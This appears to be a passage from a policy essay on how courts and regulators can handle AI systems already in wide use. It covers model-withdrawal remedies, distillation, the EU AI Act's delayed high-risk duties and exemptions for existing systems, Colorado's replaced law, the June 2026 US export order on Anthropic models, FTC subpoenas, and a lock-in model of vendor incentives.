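The timing of the order matters much more than the training bill. If the judge lets the old model stay on sale until the new one is ready, the developer avoids the $9.3 billion cost. It still gives up 51 days of computing it could have used for something else, and the new model may be worse without the disputed data. The rights holder must accept a few more months of use, for which the court could award royalties.

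The $9.3 billion is also revenue, not profit, and an order would seldom cover everything a company sells. The June 2026 export controls were an accidental test, because Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer. This frustrated technology and security companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), and some security specialists complained that they had lost a tool for finding flaws in their own code.

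But customers can adapt. The US Department of War fell out with Anthropic that March, and by mid-June it had announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). A small firm with two programmers might take longer, and an order that covered every major developer would leave customers with no supplier to switch to.

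Delay has made retraining more expensive, but developers' budgets have grown faster than the cost. The cost of the largest training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A $490 million run would have exceeded its entire computing budget in 2023 but would now equal four or five days of its computing spending. Waiting has therefore made retraining easier for the largest developers to afford, but it has also made sudden withdrawal of a model much harder on their customers.

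### Whether new models leave old violations behind

Developers replace their models so often that an old violation may become easy to undo. Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision by the time it settled, and told reporters that its newest face-recognition model, released in September 2020, used none of the app users' photos. Deleting the older models did it little harm. A court could arrange this deliberately by ordering a developer to exclude the disputed data from its next model and to withdraw the current model once the new one is ready.

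Deleting a model and its training data works only if the next model does not learn from the deleted one. Developers often train a model on text that an earlier model wrote, known as synthetic data. In distillation, they train it to imitate a stronger model's answers. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 unlicensed novels and has it write millions of stories. The developer then deletes the novels and the model, and trains a second model on the stories. The second model writes better fiction because of the novels, even though its training data contain no copies of them apart from any passages the first model had memorised.

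Whether the remedy should cover the second model depends on its purpose. The developer can mostly end the violation by screening the stories for memorised passages if the aim is to get rid of copies or personal data. But if the aim is Slaughter's, to stop a company profiting from data it took illegally, the second model is as much a product of the violation as the first. The Rite Aid order covered algorithms derived "in whole or in part" from the images, and similar wording, read literally, would cover a successor trained on synthetic data.

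Enforcing such an order would require records of where each batch of training text came from. A developer would have a reason not to keep those records if it expected the order to cover every model derived from an offending one. After five years and several generations of models, even an honest developer might not be able to say which of its models were built, directly or indirectly, using the novels.

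Distillation also passes the benefit to other companies. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If an American court ordered Anthropic to destroy a version of Claude, MiniMax could keep whatever its models had gained from that version, and the court would have no more power over MiniMax than European regulators have had over Clearview.

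## AI systems already in wide use

An order to withdraw a model would affect many people who had no part in training it. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by late October, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two groups overlap, and neither total separates heavy users from occasional ones.

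Some businesses have rebuilt their work around these systems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. If that firm lost its AI tools, it would have to scale back its plans or hire many more programmers.

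Investors also have a lot at stake. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Bloomberg compiled the total, which includes some unrelated items. On 19 November, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so members of the public would now bear part of the loss if a regulator restricted Claude.

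### What this reliance is worth in court

Judges have the most reason to sympathize with ordinary users. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction considers the public interest, and an American agency that abandons a policy has to consider the people who relied on it. But neither rule entitles users to keep a product that breaks the law. A business customer may have a stronger claim if its contract promises continued service, but that claim is against the vendor and does not stop the regulator.

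Investors' claims are much weaker. In the 2025 vaping case, the Supreme Court refused to treat a company's belief that enforcement would be lenient as a serious reliance interest. Anyone who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 did so after years of public lawsuits. If Anthropic misled them about its legal risks, they could sue it.

The $3 trillion is also a poor measure of what enforcement would destroy. The five companies have promised much of it but not yet spent it, so where they can cancel or sublet, it is not a sunk cost. A data centre can run a lawful model as easily as an unlawful one. The companies would lose most of the value only if overall demand for AI collapsed, which an order against one product would not cause.

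The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that 69% of the European Commission meetings they analysed for 2025 were with business groups and 16% were with non-governmental organisations (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). An opinion piece in Verdict (2025) cites the same groups' estimate that big technology companies had spent €151 million on lobbying in Brussels that year. These figures do not prove that lobbying caused the EU's delay, since the Commission had other reasons for it.

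Legislators can also turn reliance into a legal right by writing an exemption into a statute. The EU did this in the AI Act and then postponed the exemption's cutoff date.

### The EU's postponement

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in fields such as hiring and policing, and a year later for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting them six and twelve months, respectively, after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor questioned whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty.

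Legislators dropped the moveable deadline and adopted the latest dates as fixed ones. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. In its preamble, legislators said the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were both late. They argued that starting on time would have raised the cost of complying too much to justify keeping the date.

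Some critics of the delay want weaker rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. If she is right, companies will face much the same burden in December 2027 and have the same reason to ask for another delay.

### Six ways to treat an existing system

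The Act did not need to exempt old systems permanently. Legislators set quite different terms for different existing systems, most of them in Article 111. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the article's old and new wording together.

| Type of system | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, for private customers | December 2027, or August 2028 inside regulated products | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
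| High-risk, for public authorities | The same dates | Must comply by August 2030 |
| Part of the EU's large border, visa and criminal-record databases | August 2027 | Must comply by the end of 2030 |
| General-purpose model | August 2025 | Must comply by August 2027 |
| Generator of text, images, audio or video, which must mark its output as AI-made | August 2026 | Had to comply by 2 December 2026 |
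| Banned, such as software for making sexual images of real people without their consent | Any date | No exemption |

Legislators added the ban on sexual images in the same law that postponed the high-risk duties, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Makers of the affected AI systems had about four months' warning, regardless of how many users they already had, so legislators were willing to disrupt an established practice when they considered the harm serious enough.

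According to the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, legislators exempted existing systems to provide legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and continuity for people already using the systems. Those are good reasons for a transition period, but they do not explain why a private employer's hiring software should stay exempt in 2040 when a public authority's must comply by 2030. The EDPB and EDPS had already objected to the exemption in 2021.

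### How the exemption rewards early release

Suppose two companies develop software that ranks job applicants, and that meeting the high-risk duties would cost either of them €500,000. The first company makes its first sale in November 2027 and the second in January 2028. Each eventually sells to 1,000 employers, so the second has to recover an extra €500 from each customer. The first avoids this cost as long as it does not change the design, so it can undercut the second even on sales made in 2035.

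According to the preamble to the amending law, a company that has lawfully sold a single unit of a "type and model" before the deadline may keep selling other units of the same design without meeting the new duties. A company could therefore sell its software to one friendly customer in November 2027 and begin its main sales campaign the following year.

The exemption also discourages improvement. Suppose that in 2030 the first company finds a way to redesign its system so that it rejects fewer qualified applicants. The redesign would cost €100,000 and bring in €300,000 of extra sales. A company that already complied would do it and gain €200,000. For the exempt company, the redesign would also trigger the €500,000 in compliance costs, leaving it €300,000 worse off. It would keep the inferior version, just as owners of exempt power stations kept their old boilers.

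If companies bring 50 new kinds of high-risk system to market each month, the sixteen-month postponement exempts 800 more.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that companies had an incentive to rush the riskiest systems to market because those carry the most obligations. He gave this warning while legislators were still negotiating the delay, and it does not show that companies have done so.

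The exemption may protect companies less than it appears to. Many cannot leave software unchanged for long. A hiring tool built on another company's language model will need a new model when the developer withdraws the old one, and regulators or courts will have to decide whether that replacement is a significant change. Large customers may also insist on software that meets the new rules, and data protection and discrimination laws apply to every system, old or new.

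### Were the rules ready?

Defenders of the delay have a strong point about the standards. Rai (2026) argues in *World's Biggest AI Rulebook Is Already Being Rewritten* that the EU passed its law before it had set up an AI Office and coordinated dozens of national regulators. Rai, a lawyer based in Singapore, thinks India may be wise to build its oversight bodies before writing a comprehensive statute, though he accepts that sceptics will call this mere delay.

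A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without the standard, it has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" requires, and a small firm may have to pay consultants to do so. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure, adopted in October 2025, that lets a draft skip its final vote if an earlier consultation went well. The next month the Commission was still pressing for "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

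The quality management standard, one of the most advanced, became applicable only on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was ten weeks after the original deadline. If the duties had started in August, companies would have had to meet them without the standard, in countries where nobody was ready to check compliance. Many would probably have broken the rules unpunished. An open postponement by the legislature is better because it doesn't teach companies to ignore the law.

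Delays to technical standards do not justify postponing every duty. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell staff that it uses a high-risk system to manage them. The EDPB and EDPS had asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some obligations, such as those on transparency, but the final law postponed almost all the high-risk duties together.

The amended Article 111 ties the exemption to the date the duties start, so postponing the duties widened the exemption, and any further postponement would widen it again. Legislators could have postponed the duties but kept August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption. A system first sold in 2027 would then have had to comply from December 2027. Its maker would have had more than a year's warning and could have used any standards finished by then.

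Verdict proposed attaching conditions to the delay, including expiry dates tied to progress on the standards and public reports from companies that benefit. The conditions would have kept the extra time for companies that needed it and made it less useful to those that only wanted to avoid the rules.

### Colorado's law that never started

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI. It would have required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, starting in February 2026. The legislature then delayed the start to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the 2024 Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

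After a federal lawsuit challenged the old law, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had also confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

Colorado's narrower replacement for its AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and emphasises transparency and documentation. People can correct inaccurate personal information and in some cases ask a human to reconsider a decision. EPIC, a privacy group that wanted a stronger law, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

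Postponing the 2024 Act may have made it easier to replace. Pierson's theory of policy feedback implies that people defend a law once they benefit from it, and nobody had yet benefited from this one, while its opponents had two years to organise. But the Act was vulnerable from the start because Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it, and the Trump administration later campaigned against state AI laws.

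The new Colorado law is better designed than the EU's in one respect. It applies to decisions made on or after its starting date, whereas the EU's exemption depends on when the system was first sold. An employer that bought its software in 2024 must therefore meet the Colorado rules for each new applicant in 2027, and a vendor gains no exemption by releasing a product early.

### Switching a model off in a day

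The US government acted much faster in June 2026. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

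To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in every region, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. This all took about a day. The main difficulty was restricting the models to some users without cutting off the rest.

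The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. The letter most likely relied on a 2018 export control statute, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under that statute, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly sent such letters about selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a reported way to bypass the models' safety controls. The company replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other developers' models shared them.

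Some trusted partners regained access first. About three weeks after the order, the government lifted the restrictions altogether, DW reported. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick wrote that the controls "are withdrawn", citing his department's new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands.

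The quick reversal could mean that Anthropic had dealt with the problem and the temporary halt had served its purpose, or that officials found the order too disruptive to maintain. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they never saw the government's evidence. For the same reason, other developers learned little about what would prompt a similar letter to them.

The episode is only weak evidence that a government could withdraw a product people had depended on for years. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were new, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. The episode fits Collingridge's view that control is easiest early in a technology's life, although customers complained about even this early order.

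The order also created no lasting rule, since another official could withdraw the letter. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, and that request also applied to a single company. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. Just Security concluded that officials may have only private, one-off directives unless the government considers broader safety rules.

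### The FTC asks for documents

The Federal Trade Commission moved more slowly. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation it had begun that summer. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

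A subpoena forces a company to produce evidence but does not by itself change a product, so no customer lost access. Anthropic still warned that the investigation could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models.

This approach should hold up better in court than the June letter. The FTC is using its established power over unfair and deceptive practices, and judges are more suspicious of agencies that claim new powers. Any penalty would also have to rest on evidence that the companies could dispute. But a later commission can still change course, as the FTC did when it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr.

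### Customers who cannot easily leave

Customers as well as regulators can put pressure on a vendor. A customer who finds that a system makes biased or dangerous mistakes can complain, demand compensation or switch to a competitor. After a few years this threat may no longer be credible, because the customer has built its procedures and other software around one vendor's product.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. In their model, the vendor decides how much to spend on preventing harm, and the customer decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can punish the vendor only if there is evidence, some of which comes from the customer's monitoring.

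When there is evidence, the customer can recover part of its loss. That part shrinks as the cost of switching, *s*, grows:

Share recovered = δ / (1 + *s*)

Here δ is the share of its loss that a customer could recover if switching were free. If δ is 1, a customer with a switching cost of 1 recovers half its loss, and one with a switching cost of 9 recovers a tenth. Customers who can recover less also monitor less. The regulator then receives less evidence, so the vendor expects fewer penalties and spends less on preventing harm. The vendor may still produce all the paperwork that buyers require, which Burnat and Davidson call "proxy compliance".

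In their example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing to prevent it.

| Switching cost | Independent audits | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | 37% |
| 1 | No | 27% |
| 1 | Yes | 0% |

The audits account for most of the reduction in the chance of harm. In the same equations, an audit a fifth as strong, with the switching cost still at 9, gives about a 19% chance of harm. That is lower than easier switching achieves by itself, because the auditor doesn't need the customer's help to find evidence.

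Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and did not test the model on real companies. Switching may also be easier than they assume, as the Department of War's quick move away from Anthropic suggests. But a hospital that has adapted one vendor's software to its own records would probably find switching much harder.

If the model is roughly right, customers lose bargaining power while regulators wait, and regulators could easily overlook this. Customers are in the best position to demand access for auditors, or the right to take their data elsewhere, before they sign the first contract. The longer they use a system, the less they can insist on, and the less evidence they collect for a regulator that acts later.

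A regulator that acts late can still require independent audits, incident reports and easy transfer of data without withdrawing the product, so these measures are useful for systems that many people already depend on. The EU's exemption weakens such measures. An employer that buys new hiring software after December 2027 will be entitled to instructions describing its accuracy and known risks, but one that buys an exempt product will have no right to them under the Act.
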